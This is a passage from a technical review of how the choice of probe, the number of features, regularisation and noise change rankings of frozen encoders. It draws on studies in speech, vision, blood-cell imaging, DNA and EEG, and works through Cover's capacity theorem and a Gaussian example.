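| Transcribing Welsh | Recurrent network | Small network reading one frame at a time | 50.6% → 74.5% word errors | 0.62 |
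| Transcribing Basque | Recurrent network | Small network reading one frame at a time | 44.7% → 69.5% word errors | 0.15 |
| Speaker verification | X-vector network | ECAPA-TDNN | 5.2% → 2.8% equal error rate | 0.75 |
| Emotion recognition | Average over time, then linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 67.7% → 73.0% accuracy | 0.22 |
| Intent classification | Average over time, then linear | Recurrent network, then linear | 62.1% → 79.0% accuracy | 0.66 |

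A frame here is the feature vector for 20 milliseconds of sound. The paper reports 0.34 for emotion recognition, but the value calculated from the accuracies in its results table is 0.22. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation calculated from the same accuracies is 0.34, so the two columns are probably swapped for that task.

The largest improvement was in speaker verification, where the new probe cut the average error rate by 46.5%. In intent classification (working out what a user wants from a home assistant), average accuracy rose by 27.3% in relative terms. The gains differed between encoders, so the rankings changed too. In Basque, wav2vec 2.0 Large was the best of the nine encoders with the recurrent network and the worst with the small network.

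The new probes also changed how much larger encoders appeared to help. With the linear probe, all four Large encoders recognised emotions better than their Base versions. With ECAPA-TDNN, a network that combines information across time, three of the four Base versions did better, though data2vec Base led by only 0.7 points. In intent classification, the average gap between Large and Base shrank from 14.2 points to 3.3. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that benchmarks with simple probes have encouraged developers to build larger encoders than they need. In speaker verification, DistilHuBERT with ECAPA-TDNN had a slightly lower error rate than WavLM Large with the usual probe (2.85% against 2.98%), although DistilHuBERT has less than a thirteenth as many parameters as WavLM Large.

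The rankings differ partly because the probes used different features. Each probe in this study read a weighted average of all the encoder's layers, with weights learned during probe training. For emotion recognition, the linear probe put nearly all the weight on a single late layer, whereas ECAPA-TDNN spread it over several, including early ones. When Zaiem and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN on four encoders with the linear probe's layer weights, accuracy averaged 68.6%, compared with 73.3% when ECAPA-TDNN learned its own. The linear probe gained nothing from ECAPA-TDNN's weights. ECAPA-TDNN therefore did better largely because it could use layers that didn't help the linear probe, so the two rankings are in effect rankings of different features.

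One objection to using a powerful probe is that high accuracy may come from the probe rather than the learned features. Zaiem and colleagues checked this by feeding the same probes plain spectrograms, which record how much energy the sound has at each frequency. On emotion recognition, spectrograms with ECAPA-TDNN reached 65.7%, close to the 67.7% that the learned features averaged with a linear probe. On speaker verification, spectrograms beat two of the nine encoders. The objection therefore has some force for those two tasks, but less for intent classification, where the learned features averaged 79.0% and spectrograms reached 42.3% with the same probe.

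LibriSpeech was the exception, and a third probe also left its ranking almost unchanged ($\rho=0.98$). Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the encoders are biased towards this dataset, because developers routinely include it in pretraining. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the encoders fell into groups with very different error rates. With the usual probe, the word error rate was 3.1% to 3.7% for the Large encoders, 5.3% to 6.2% for the Base encoders, and 14.0% for DistilHuBERT. Replacing the recurrent network with a Conformer added 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, too little to move any encoder into another group.

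SUPERB had two tracks in which entrants could choose their own probes, but nobody had submitted to either by the time of the study. Zaiem and colleagues responded by releasing their code as a multi-probe benchmark, MP3S, within the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain. They did not recommend abandoning probes, because the probe-free measures they tried were poor predictors of performance with the best probes.

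### Image encoders that spread information over patches

Something similar happens with images. Vision transformers, the usual design for image encoders, compute a summary vector and one feature vector for each patch of the image, but a standard linear probe usually uses only the summary. This works better for encoders such as DINO, whose training directly shapes the summary, than for MAE, which is trained to reconstruct hidden patches and doesn't need an informative summary to do so.

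An attentive probe reads the patches and learns which to emphasise. In the version proposed in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, the probe learns several query vectors $u_1,\dots,u_M$. Each query gives every patch vector $x_i$ a weight, and the probe adds up the weighted patches:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(u_j^{\top}x_i)}{\sum_k \exp(u_j^{\top}x_k)},\qquad y_j = W_j\sum_i a_{ij}\,x_i$$

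The learned matrix $W_j$ reduces the dimension of the result. A linear classifier is then applied to the concatenation of $y_1,\dots,y_M$. If the queries are all zero, every patch has the same weight, so the probe averages the patches.

These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | 8.3% | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| SimMIM (Base) | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% |
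| MAE (Base) | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| BYOL (ResNet-50) | 64.8% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| DINO (Base) | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP (Large) | 77.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| CAPI (Large) | 76.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |

DiT, which generates images, gained 24.3 points from the attentive probe, while DINO gained 0.5. MAE and CAPI, which both learn by predicting hidden patches, overtook BYOL and CLIP respectively.

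More parameters cannot be the whole reason for these gains. A small attentive probe on MAE reached 70.3% with about 200,000 parameters, while the linear probe reached 67.7% with almost four times as many. Being able to choose among the patches helped, whereas access to them alone was not enough. A linear probe on the patches' plain average scored only 66.7%. A single learned set of weights raised this to about 72%, and the full method with twelve queries raised it to 75.1%.

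Changing the probe affects the overall ranking less than these examples suggest. For the 19 encoders with results for both probes, the linear and attentive accuracies have a rank correlation of 0.98. The encoders that gained most started so far behind that they mostly stayed behind, and the margins in the two reversals are 0.5 and 0.2 points. The order still changes among the leading encoders, where SigLIP rises from fifth to third and the large DINOv2 model drops from joint second to fifth.

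The attentive probe's ranking may not be right either. The probe narrows DINO's lead over MAE from 9.6 points to 2.2, but after fine-tuning, the Base version of MAE reaches 83.6% and that of DINO 82.8%, according to their developers' reports, which used different training setups. Someone who used the attentive probe to choose a model for fine-tuning would still pick DINO, which had the lower reported accuracy after fine-tuning.

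### Blood cells from an unfamiliar scanner

In many applications, a probe is used on data unlike its training data. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, studied this with microscope images of white blood cells. They trained probes on the outputs of 15 frozen encoders to sort cells into five types, using images from one source, and then tested the probes on images from three other sources with different equipment. Scores are macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cells and false alarms within each type and then averages over the types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

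On new images from the original source, logistic regression scored between 0.980 and 0.997 with every encoder. On the other sources, scores fell by 34% to 72% and the encoders' ranking changed. DinoBloom-L, a specialist blood-cell encoder, came first on the original source and tenth on MLL23, the dataset that differed most from it. It scored 0.552 on MLL23, where the best encoder, RedDino, scored 0.704.

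The correlations in this study compare a probe's ranking of encoders on familiar images with the same probe's ranking on images from a new source, whereas those for speech compare the rankings of different probes. Sharma and Tapadiva trained on each of the four datasets in turn, which gave 12 pairs of sources. The median correlation was 0.45 for logistic regression and 0.65 for the 1-nearest-neighbour method. In 8 of the 12 pairs, the encoder that ranked first on familiar images with logistic regression did not rank first on the new ones.

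They tried further probes with the original training source:

| Probe | Score on familiar images | $\rho$, Matek | $\rho$, MLL23 | $\rho$, Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, $C=0.01$ | 0.991 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression, $C=1$ | 0.990 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression, $C=100$ | 0.989 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Linear SVM | 0.990 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Nearest class average | 0.890 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
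| 1-nearest-neighbour | 0.943 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.34 |

No probe was reliable on all three datasets. The linear SVM's ranking on familiar images did not predict its ranking at all on Raabin, a set partly photographed with a smartphone. Even the 1-nearest-neighbour method reached only 0.34 there. The scores on familiar images would not have helped to choose a probe, since the four linear probes scored within 0.002 of each other.

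Crowding near the maximum score explains some of this. If the scores of 15 encoders fall within a range of 0.017, small chance differences determine their order, so that order can predict very little. The 1-nearest-neighbour method gave lower scores on familiar images, which leaves more room for real differences. But the nearest-class-average probe gave even lower scores, and its rankings carried over less well on average, so crowding cannot be the only cause.

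Another cause is that the features also encode which equipment took the picture. A linear classifier could identify an image's source with at least 99% accuracy for 11 of the encoders. When Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three directions in which features differed most between sources and retrained the probes, the average score on new sources rose by 0.063, and the score on familiar images did not fall. The original probes had evidently given weight to these directions, which lowered their scores only on new sources.

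The advantage of nearest neighbours is also smaller in practice than the medians suggest. On MLL23, the encoder that scores highest on familiar images scores 0.151 below the best available encoder with the linear probe and 0.088 below it with nearest neighbours. On Raabin, the gap is 0.064 with the linear probe and 0.129 with nearest neighbours. Each correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 15 encoders, as Sharma and Tapadiva acknowledge. DinoBloom's pretraining data also included all three new sources, so its results don't show how it would perform on images from equipment not represented in that data.

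### DNA models and a more flexible probe

*GENEB* is the main evidence that the choice of probe can be unimportant. The full benchmark ranks 40 DNA models on 100 tasks, such as finding the places where a cell cuts and rejoins genetic messages, using logistic regression as the probe. To test that choice, Ledneva and colleagues re-evaluated 11 models on one task from each of 13 categories, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They scored both probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

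The correlation of 0.97 worked out above comes from the average scores. The largest change was a gain of 0.052 for HyenaDNA, and the same five models led both lists. Ledneva and colleagues conclude that the linear classifier's rankings are a reliable proxy for the neural network's, at least for the models and tasks they tested.

That conclusion holds better for averages than for single tasks. The median correlation within a task was 0.86, but the correlation was 0.39 for one promoter task and −0.08 for a task on regulatory regions, where the models' scores were almost equal. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.96 across all 143 combinations of model and task. That figure is weak evidence about the ranking of models, because it would be high whenever the same tasks were hard for both probes.

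In a second check in the same paper, Ledneva and colleagues kept logistic regression and varied its $C$ from 0.01 to 100. With all the training data, the rankings at different values had an average correlation of 0.77 and a minimum of 0.44. The average score of one model, LucaOne, ranged from 0.415 to 0.614, which is more than the difference between the best and worst of the 11 models at the standard setting. Changing the linear probe's regularisation strength therefore changed the ranking more than replacing the probe with a neural network did. Neighbouring values of $C$ mostly gave similar rankings, so a sensible default may do little harm, but an evaluator who reports results for only one value can't tell whether it does.

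With a single training example per class, the rankings hardly changed with $C$ (the average correlation was 0.99). Ledneva and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the representation matters most when labels are scarce. For two-class tasks, though, the result follows mathematically, because logistic regression trained on one example of each class puts its boundary halfway between them and perpendicular to the line joining them, whatever the penalty. Changing $C$ affects how confident the predictions are but not which class is predicted.

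### Brain recordings and the training of the probe

*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) suggests that how a probe is trained matters more than its form. The paper re-examines a claim by Dani and Liebe about detecting epileptic seizures from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Dani and Liebe continued the pretraining of two encoders, BIOT and CBraMod, on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset, and reported that this adaptation improved detection by 36.2 and 29.5 points over the original frozen encoders. The points are ROC-AUC on a scale of 100, the probability that a randomly chosen seizure window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The study ranks only two versions of each encoder, adapted and original.

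Most of the reported gain came from a default in the released code, which adapted an encoder with random starting weights and compared it with a pretrained one, rather than from the probe. But the probe had a large effect on CBraMod's results. Its input came from a final layer meant for reconstructing the signal, and dropout (random changes normally used only in training) was still switched on. Using the encoder's own output with dropout off raised the original CBraMod's score from 65.4 to 92.0, and the gain from adaptation fell from 8.7 points to 0.01.

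Johny and Sankoorikal then tested both encoders on two datasets, one of them in two versions, holding out each of five groups of patients in turn. They counted a difference as consistent if it averaged more than 3 points and had the same sign for at least four of the five groups. A linear probe and a neural network led to the same conclusion in all six combinations of encoder and data. Standardising the features changed the conclusion in two of the six, both for BIOT.

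Training the probe properly also made a large difference. The fixed recipe used one learning rate and 10 passes through the data. The tuned version tried 30 settings for up to 500 passes and stopped when results on validation data no longer improved. With the same frozen features, BIOT's gain from adaptation changed as follows:

| Data | Fixed training | Tuned training |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | +1.9 | −0.5 |
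| Siena | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena, filtered | +4.1 | −0.1 |

The original BIOT encoder scored 51.3 on Siena with the fixed recipe, barely better than guessing, and 73.6 with the tuned one. Most of the apparent benefit of adaptation was a difference between two badly trained probes. The uncertainty in the tuned Siena results still allows for a small gain of about 4 points from adaptation.

The choice of pass to report can also matter. In one set of five runs of the released code, four scored about 88, but the fifth scored 78.9 because the selection rule had kept its probe from after the first pass. Using the last pass instead raised the average from 86.5 to 88.6.

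In the most striking reversal, a probe on BIOT with random weights scored 90.1 on the original study's two test patients, while a probe on the pretrained version scored 55.0. Tuning reduced this gap from 35 points to 12. Random BIOT features are 3.5 to 11 times larger than the pretrained ones, so a probe with a short, fixed training schedule can fit them faster, as in the faint and loud versions of Example 2. The choice of patients also mattered, since neither version led consistently across the five groups of patients on the same dataset.

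### Why some rankings hold

If one encoder leads another by 3 points, a new probe reverses their order only if it helps the second encoder by over 3 points more than the first. A ranking is therefore safe when the gaps between encoders are large compared with the differences in how much each one gains. The published scores fit this simple account well:

| Change of probe | Range of scores before | Change in score | $\rho$ |
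|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: linear to attentive | 32.7% to 86.6% | +0.4 to +24.3 | 0.98 |
| LibriSpeech: recurrent network to Conformer | 3.1% to 14.0% errors | +0.3 to +1.0 | 0.97 |
| DNA, average over tasks: linear to neural network | 0.43 to 0.61 | −0.01 to +0.05 | 0.97 |
| Speech intent: linear to recurrent network | 46.6% to 78.8% | +7.0 to +28.3 | 0.66 |
| Speech emotion: linear to ECAPA-TDNN | 63.0% to 75.3% | −0.9 to +10.7 | 0.22 |
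| Basque: recurrent to frame-by-frame network | 38.0% to 51.2% errors | +14.1 to +40.5 | 0.15 |

Some of the gains on ImageNet were large, but they went to encoders that were even further behind. A high correlation can thus come from including a few very weak encoders that would rank low under any probe, and it is weak evidence about the order of the best encoders. On saturated benchmarks, such as the familiar blood-cell images, all the encoders score so close together that random variation between repeated runs can reorder them even without a change of probe.

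How much the gains differ between encoders seems to depend on what information each probe receives. In *GENEB*, both probes received the same vector, an average over the whole DNA sequence, so the neural network could only combine the same numbers more flexibly. The new probes for emotion and intent could use the order of the frames, which averaging had removed, and the attentive probes could select among patches. The Basque comparison instead replaced a probe that used the whole recording with one that used a single frame at a time. Information is located in different parts of different encoders' outputs, so giving a probe access to more or less of the output helps or hurts some encoders much more than others. This explanation is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways. A direct test would give linear and nonlinear probes both the averaged and the full features of the same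 encoders.

An evaluator can check for such effects with little computation by repeating the evaluation on stored features with a tuned penalty, with standardised features and with a probe that reads the unaveraged output. These checks would have exposed most of the reversals described here, but not the failure on new scanners, where the order changed although the probe stayed the same. For such failures, Sharma and Tapadiva recommend choosing encoders by their results on labelled data from several representative sources.

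## How feature count and noise change rankings

*Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* (Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych, 2019) reports that published sentence encoders produced anywhere from 300 to about 24,000 features. The popular evaluation tool SentEval applied the same logistic regression to all of them.

Extra features can help a probe, because each may carry information about the label. They can also hurt it, because the classes in a finite training set differ by chance along every direction, and each extra feature adds another chance difference that the probe can fit as if it were signal. Whether extra features help or hurt overall depends on the number of labelled examples, the noise and the regularisation strength, so changing any of these can change how encoders rank even if the probe family stays the same.

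### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated how much room a linear function has for fitting accidents. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and give each one of two labels by tossing a coin. There are $2^N$ possible labellings. The number that a hyperplane through the origin can separate without error is

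$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The positions of the points do not matter, as long as every set of $d$ points is linearly independent. An intercept adds one weight to the probe, which counts as one more dimension.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that starts by adding one new point to the $N$ old ones. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to one separable labelling of the larger set, or to two if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that hyperplane can put the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so this happens for $C(N,d-1)$ labellings. Therefore $C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1)$, and applying this recursion from the two labellings of a single point gives the formula.

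With $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane can separate every labelling if $N \le d$ and exactly half of them if $N = 2d$. In high dimensions, almost all labellings are separable when $N$ is slightly below $2d$, and almost none when it is slightly above. Cover therefore puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two random points per weight. A probe with an intercept can thus fit random labels on up to about 1,026 points with 512 features and 2,562 with 1,280, even though those labels contain nothing to learn.

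Perfect training accuracy below this limit is not evidence of signal. Cover also calculated how often a new point's label is ambiguous, meaning that different hyperplanes separating the training data would give it different labels. In high dimensions, almost all new points are ambiguous until $N$ passes $2d$, and by his formula about a third still are at $N=4d$.

These results assume random labels. Cover points out that they ignore the tendency of real classes to cluster, and of training methods to put the boundary midway between classes. The theorem gives a probe's capacity to fit chance patterns, but how much of that capacity the probe uses depends largely on its regularisation.

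### A case small enough to calculate

Suppose two classes are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The evaluator knows the midpoint between the means, which serves as the origin, and has $n$ training examples per class. The probe computes $w$, the first class's sample mean minus the second's, and assigns a new example $x$ to the first class if $w^{\top}x>0$. Ridge regression with a very strong penalty chooses the same direction.

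Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means. Each sample mean has an error with variance $1/n$ in every feature, so $w=\delta+e$, where $e$ has variance $2/n$ in every feature. A new example from the first class is $x=\delta/2+z$, where $z$ is unit noise, and therefore

$$w^{\top}x=\frac{\Delta^2}{2}+\frac{e^{\top}\delta}{2}+w^{\top}z.$$

The middle term averages zero and is small unless $n$ is tiny. The last term is Gaussian noise with variance $\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is $\Delta^2+2d/n$ on average. The probe is right when the sum is positive, so

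$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+2d/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A feature that adds signal increases $\Delta$. A feature without signal only adds $2/n$ under the square root.

Now compare representation A, with $\Delta=2$ and 1,000 features, with representation B, with $\Delta=1.5$ and 10 features:

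| Examples per class | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 76% |
| 500 | 76% | 77% |
| 5,000 | 83% | 77% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 77% |

The ranking changes at about 620 examples per class. With 50 examples, $2d/n$ is 40 for A while $\Delta^2$ is 4, so about nine tenths of the squared length of A's weight vector is estimation error. Each ranking is correct for someone with the number of labels it was measured at.

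Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, proved a more general formula. It reduces to this one when the classes have equal numbers of examples, even if the probe has to estimate the halfway point. They also proved that when the signal is too weak for the number of features, accuracy can fall to chance on a problem that is perfectly solvable with the true means. In one of their simulations, about 90 of 4,500 features carried signal, and each class had 30 training examples. The error rate was 25% with all the features but about 1% with a small number chosen by a statistical test on the training data.

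Real encoders show a similar trade-off. Among the 169 image encoders that Dubois and colleagues studied, those with more features tended to have lower usability error but higher probe generalisation error. The trade-off depended on the number of directions in which the features vary, rather than the nominal count. Changing the count for a single encoder had the same effect. When 384 features were taken from a small MUGS encoder instead of 1,536, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 77.0% with all the ImageNet labels but rose from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labelled images per class. An MSN encoder with the same architecture scored 60.4% with three images per class, so using the smaller MUGS feature set removed most of MSN's lead. However, the two MUGS sets came from different layers, so they differed in content as well as size.

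### Noise in the features and in the labels

Feature noise makes the class means harder to tell apart. If every feature receives extra independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, the clouds widen to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\tau^2}$. Dividing the features by this number restores unit noise and leaves the means closer together:

$$\Delta'=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}.$$

If the extra noise is as large as the original spread ($\tau=1$), A's $\Delta$ falls from 2 to 1.41. With 5,000 examples per class, A's accuracy drops from 83% to 74%, below B's 77%. Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise and raises $\Delta$. This matters for neurons because their responses vary between presentations of the same stimulus. Researchers comparing cortex with artificial networks therefore sometimes add matching noise to the network's features.

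Label noise puts some training examples in the wrong class without changing their features. If a share $\eta$ of the labels in each class is wrong, the expected difference between the sample means shrinks to $(1-2\eta)\delta$, while the error $e$ stays about the same size. The probe then performs roughly as if it had $n(1-2\eta)^2$ correctly labelled examples per class. With 40% wrong labels, 5,000 examples are equivalent to about 200 correctly labelled ones. A's accuracy falls from 83% to 70% and B's stays at 77%, so B again ranks above A.

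The loss is smaller with more classes because the wrong labels are spread over all of them. With ten equally common classes and 40% wrong labels, the effective number of examples falls to 0.31 of the actual number by the same calculation, instead of 0.04.

### Three image encoders and 40% wrong labels

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, tested label noise on three image encoders trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which each produce 512 features, and EfficientNet-B0, which produces 1,280. They trained logistic regression probes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing some of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. They then tested the probes on correct labels.

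| Encoder | Features | Correct labels, $C=1$ | 40% wrong, $C=1$ | 40% wrong, fewer components | 40% wrong, tuned $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 88.8% | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 82.6% | 61.4% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 80.7% | 58.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |

With correct labels, EfficientNet-B0 led ResNet-18 by 6.2 points. With 40% wrong labels and the same $C$, it came last, 11.2 points behind. Tuning $C$ for each encoder put it back in first place by 7.3 points. The probes in the column for correct labels were trained on 5,000 images. The others were trained on 4,000, and Wang and Zhang used another 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose the settings.

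Cover's formula gives a rough idea of how much more freedom a linear probe has to fit labels with 1,280 features than with 512. Any two of the ten classes together contain about 1,000 of the 5,000 training images. A linear function of 1,280 features can fit every possible two-class labelling of 1,000 points, whereas one of 512 features can fit about 79% of them. A ten-class probe has to separate all the pairs at once, so it has less freedom than a probe that separates only one pair.

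To find out where the probe was overfitting, Wang and Zhang repeated the evaluation with only the first few principal components of the features, then gradually added more. They computed the components without using the labels. Using all the components only rotates the features, which doesn't change the probe's accuracy, so any improvement with fewer must come from removing the rest. With correct labels, no smaller number of components did better than the full set. With 40% wrong labels and probes trained on all 5,000 images, EfficientNet-B0 did best with about 60 components, which raised accuracy from 49.0% to 85.0%. For every encoder, the first 40 components contained at least 98.5% of the measured differences between class means, so the probe had used the remaining directions mostly to fit wrong labels.

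Random projections served as a control because they reduce the number of dimensions equally but ignore which directions vary most. The best random projection improved EfficientNet-B0 by 27 points, compared with 36 for principal components. For the other two encoders, it gave a little over half of the gain from principal components. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the probe fewer directions, and the rest came from keeping the directions that vary most.

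Wang and Zhang examined overfitting within each encoder, and the reversal appears only when their results tables are compared across encoders. This comparison does not show that feature count caused the reversal, since EfficientNet-B0 also has a different architecture from the other two. Its features may also differ in scale, in which case $C=1$ would not be the same effective penalty for all three. The random projections are better evidence about the effect of feature count, because they change it within one encoder. The study used only three repetitions, and it tested only artificial label errors and convolutional networks. At 20% wrong labels, EfficientNet-B0 came last of the three in one set of runs and second in the other.

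Label noise does not always change the ranking. *Label Noise* (2024) also fitted logistic regression to CIFAR-10 features and compared DINOv2 with a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled CIFAR images. DINOv2 led by 99.3% to 92.5% at the lowest noise level and stayed ahead at almost every other level. ResNet-50 overtook it, by 83.9% to 76.9%, only just before the noise left the labels with no information and both classifiers could only guess.

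### High scores from simple and untrained encoders

If extra features can raise accuracy by themselves, a large encoder may score well without having learned much. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) gave an early warning of this in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They learned features from small image patches with four simple methods, including k-means clustering, which represents each patch by its distances to a set of typical patches. They trained a linear SVM on the features and chose its regularisation by cross-validation.

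Accuracy generally rose with the number of features for every method tested. On CIFAR-10, k-means reached 77.9% with 1,600 features, just below the 78.9% of a two-layer deep belief network. With 4,000 features it reached 79.6%, the best published result at the time. Adding features therefore reversed the ranking of a shallow method and a deep one. The result supports using many nonlinear features, but it doesn't show that random features would do as well, because these were learned from unlabelled images.

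*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) tested that claim on sentences. Its encoders combined ordinary pretrained word vectors using random, untrained weights. The simplest multiplied each word's 300-number vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 features, then pooled these over the sentence, for example by taking the largest value of each feature. The most successful was an echo state network, a random recurrent network that reads the words in order. The paper compared these encoders with InferSent, which was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train.

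Across ten tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average, and SkipThought trailed it by 0.4, though SkipThought's older word vectors put it at some disadvantage. The size of InferSent's lead depended heavily on the baseline. In classifying questions by type, InferSent scored 90.8%, compared with 81.5% for a plain average of the 300-number word vectors and 88.8% for the simplest random encoder with 4,096 features. Most of its lead over the plain average came from comparing 4,096 features with 300. When Wieting and Kiela enlarged the echo state network to 24,576 features, it scored 92.2%, higher than InferSent.

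More features did not always help. Some random encoders began to overfit at the largest sizes, and randomly projecting SkipThought's features up to 24,576 dimensions lowered its score on eight of the ten tasks. A linear projection changes the optimisation problem for a linear probe but adds no new decision boundaries. The benefit of extra features comes from new nonlinear functions of the input, such as those created by pooling after the projection.

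The trained encoder SkipThought detected swapped neighbouring words 69.4% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the echo state network and about 50% for the simplest random encoder, so the results did not show that training was useless. Knowing which words a sentence contains helps on the usual tasks, and pretrained word vectors already supply much of that information.

Untrained networks remain a useful control because they have the same number of features as the trained version. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) applies this control to encoders of brain scans and finds that features can reveal where a scan was made even before the network is trained. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared pretrained encoders of electrical brain activity with randomly initialised copies. The random copy did at least as well for three of six models on sleep staging and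 three of six on emotion recognition. On detecting the brain's response to an event, the pretrained encoder scored higher for five of six models, by 0.032 to 0.065. But two random copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so a single untrained copy is too imprecise a baseline for measuring gains that small.

### Tests at equal size

Eger and colleagues tested how much the ranking of sentence encoders depended on their number of features. They trained word vectors of increasing length, averaged them over each sentence and used the averages as features for logistic regression. The mean score on six tasks rose with length, at a decreasing rate. Two more sophisticated encoders, Universal Sentence Encoder (512 features) and Sent2Vec (700), had little or no advantage over simple averages of the same size. Eger and colleagues concluded that logistic regression favours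 larger representations, and recommended comparing encoders of the same size. They also recommended reporting results for a small neural network alongside logistic regression, and tuning normalisation for each encoder, because normalisation changed the order of some of them.

Later tests suggest that an embedding's nominal size is often a poor guide to how many features a classifier needs. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) added the principal components of 300-dimensional word vectors one at a time and found that accuracy on nine sentence tasks levelled off at around 200. Newer text encoders differ much more in how far they can be cut. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), gte-Qwen2 lost very little classification accuracy when cut to 8 features, about 0.2% of its original number, while E5-large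 lost about 13 points when cut to 128, or 12.5% of its features. A ranking of these encoders at full size could therefore differ considerably from one at a small common size.

Input size also affects results when the probe predicts a model's features instead of using them as input. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts a speech model's features from groups of linguistic and acoustic properties to measure how much each group contributes. The word identity group had 100 numbers and the acoustic group had 25. When the researchers reduced the word identity group to 25 principal components, its measured contribution fell to about 57% of the original. Comparing the groups at their original sizes would have overstated the importance of word identity relative to sound.

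### What the remedies distort

The simplest remedy is to keep an equal number of features from each representation, chosen at random. This makes sense for recorded neurons, because the number of electrodes is not a property of the brain area. An encoder's feature count is part of its design, though, and its users will normally have all the features. Discarding some penalises encoders that spread their signal over many features. If A's signal is spread evenly over its 1,000 features, keeping a fraction $f$ of them multiplies the quantity inside $\Phi$ by $\sqrt f$, whatever the number of examples. Cutting A to 10 features, to match B, would limit its accuracy to 54% even with unlimited labels.

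In practice, features often overlap, and the loss is then much smaller. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the features of text encoders only slightly harmed classification and retrieval. The effect can still vary between models. When *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) removed random directions from the features of vision-language encoders, performance fell sharply for one CLIP model but improved slightly for a SigLIP2 model. These models classified images without a trained probe, so a change in how well a probe fitted its training data cannot explain the losses.

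Projecting all representations to a common number of dimensions keeps some information from every feature. A random projection treats all directions alike, but in the Gaussian case it lowers accuracy by shrinking the argument of $\Phi$ by the same factor of $\sqrt f$ on average, even if all the signal is in one feature. Random projection cannot help the difference-of-means probe. The large gains from it in Wang and Zhang's study are therefore a sign that logistic regression with $C=1$ was too weakly regularised for noisy labels.

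Principal components usually preserve more signal, but they favour encoders whose signal lies in the directions of greatest variance. In the faint version of Example 2, keeping one component would keep the loud noise and discard the label. The effect on real encoders depends on the task and the probe:

- *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal* (2026), a benchmark on groups of bacterial and fungal genes, reduced nine representations to 256 components. Predictions of the type of gene cluster hardly changed, but most encoders became better at predicting chemical properties. A simple count of protein parts then beat the other eight on those properties.
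- *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reduced image and text features to 96 dimensions. Principal components worked better than random projections with TabPFN, a pretrained classifier for tables, but the reduction lowered the accuracy of logistic regression.

Tuning the regularisation for each representation is the best-supported approach. It keeps all the features, and in Wang and Zhang's study it beat reducing them to a selected number of principal components in all six combinations of encoder and noise level, by 1.8 to 3.9 points. Kutluozen and colleagues found that tuning more than halved the gap between a trained and an untrained network. Fixed settings are still common. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026), a comparison of encoders for particle-detector data, used $C=1$ for every trained and untrained encoder. All of them had 512 standardised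 features, so feature count and scale did not differ, but the best penalty may have.

Tuning needs validation data, and a real project with noisy labels may not have 1,000 correct ones, as Wang and Zhang did. Random errors in the validation labels would make the choice of $C$ less precise but would not bias it, whereas systematic errors could. With only a few labels per class, little data is left for tuning, and the chosen penalty will vary from sample to sample. A tuned score also describes what a careful user can get from the features. Someone who will leave $C$ at its default on noisy labels is better served by the encoder that works best at that setting, even if another would score higher after tuning.

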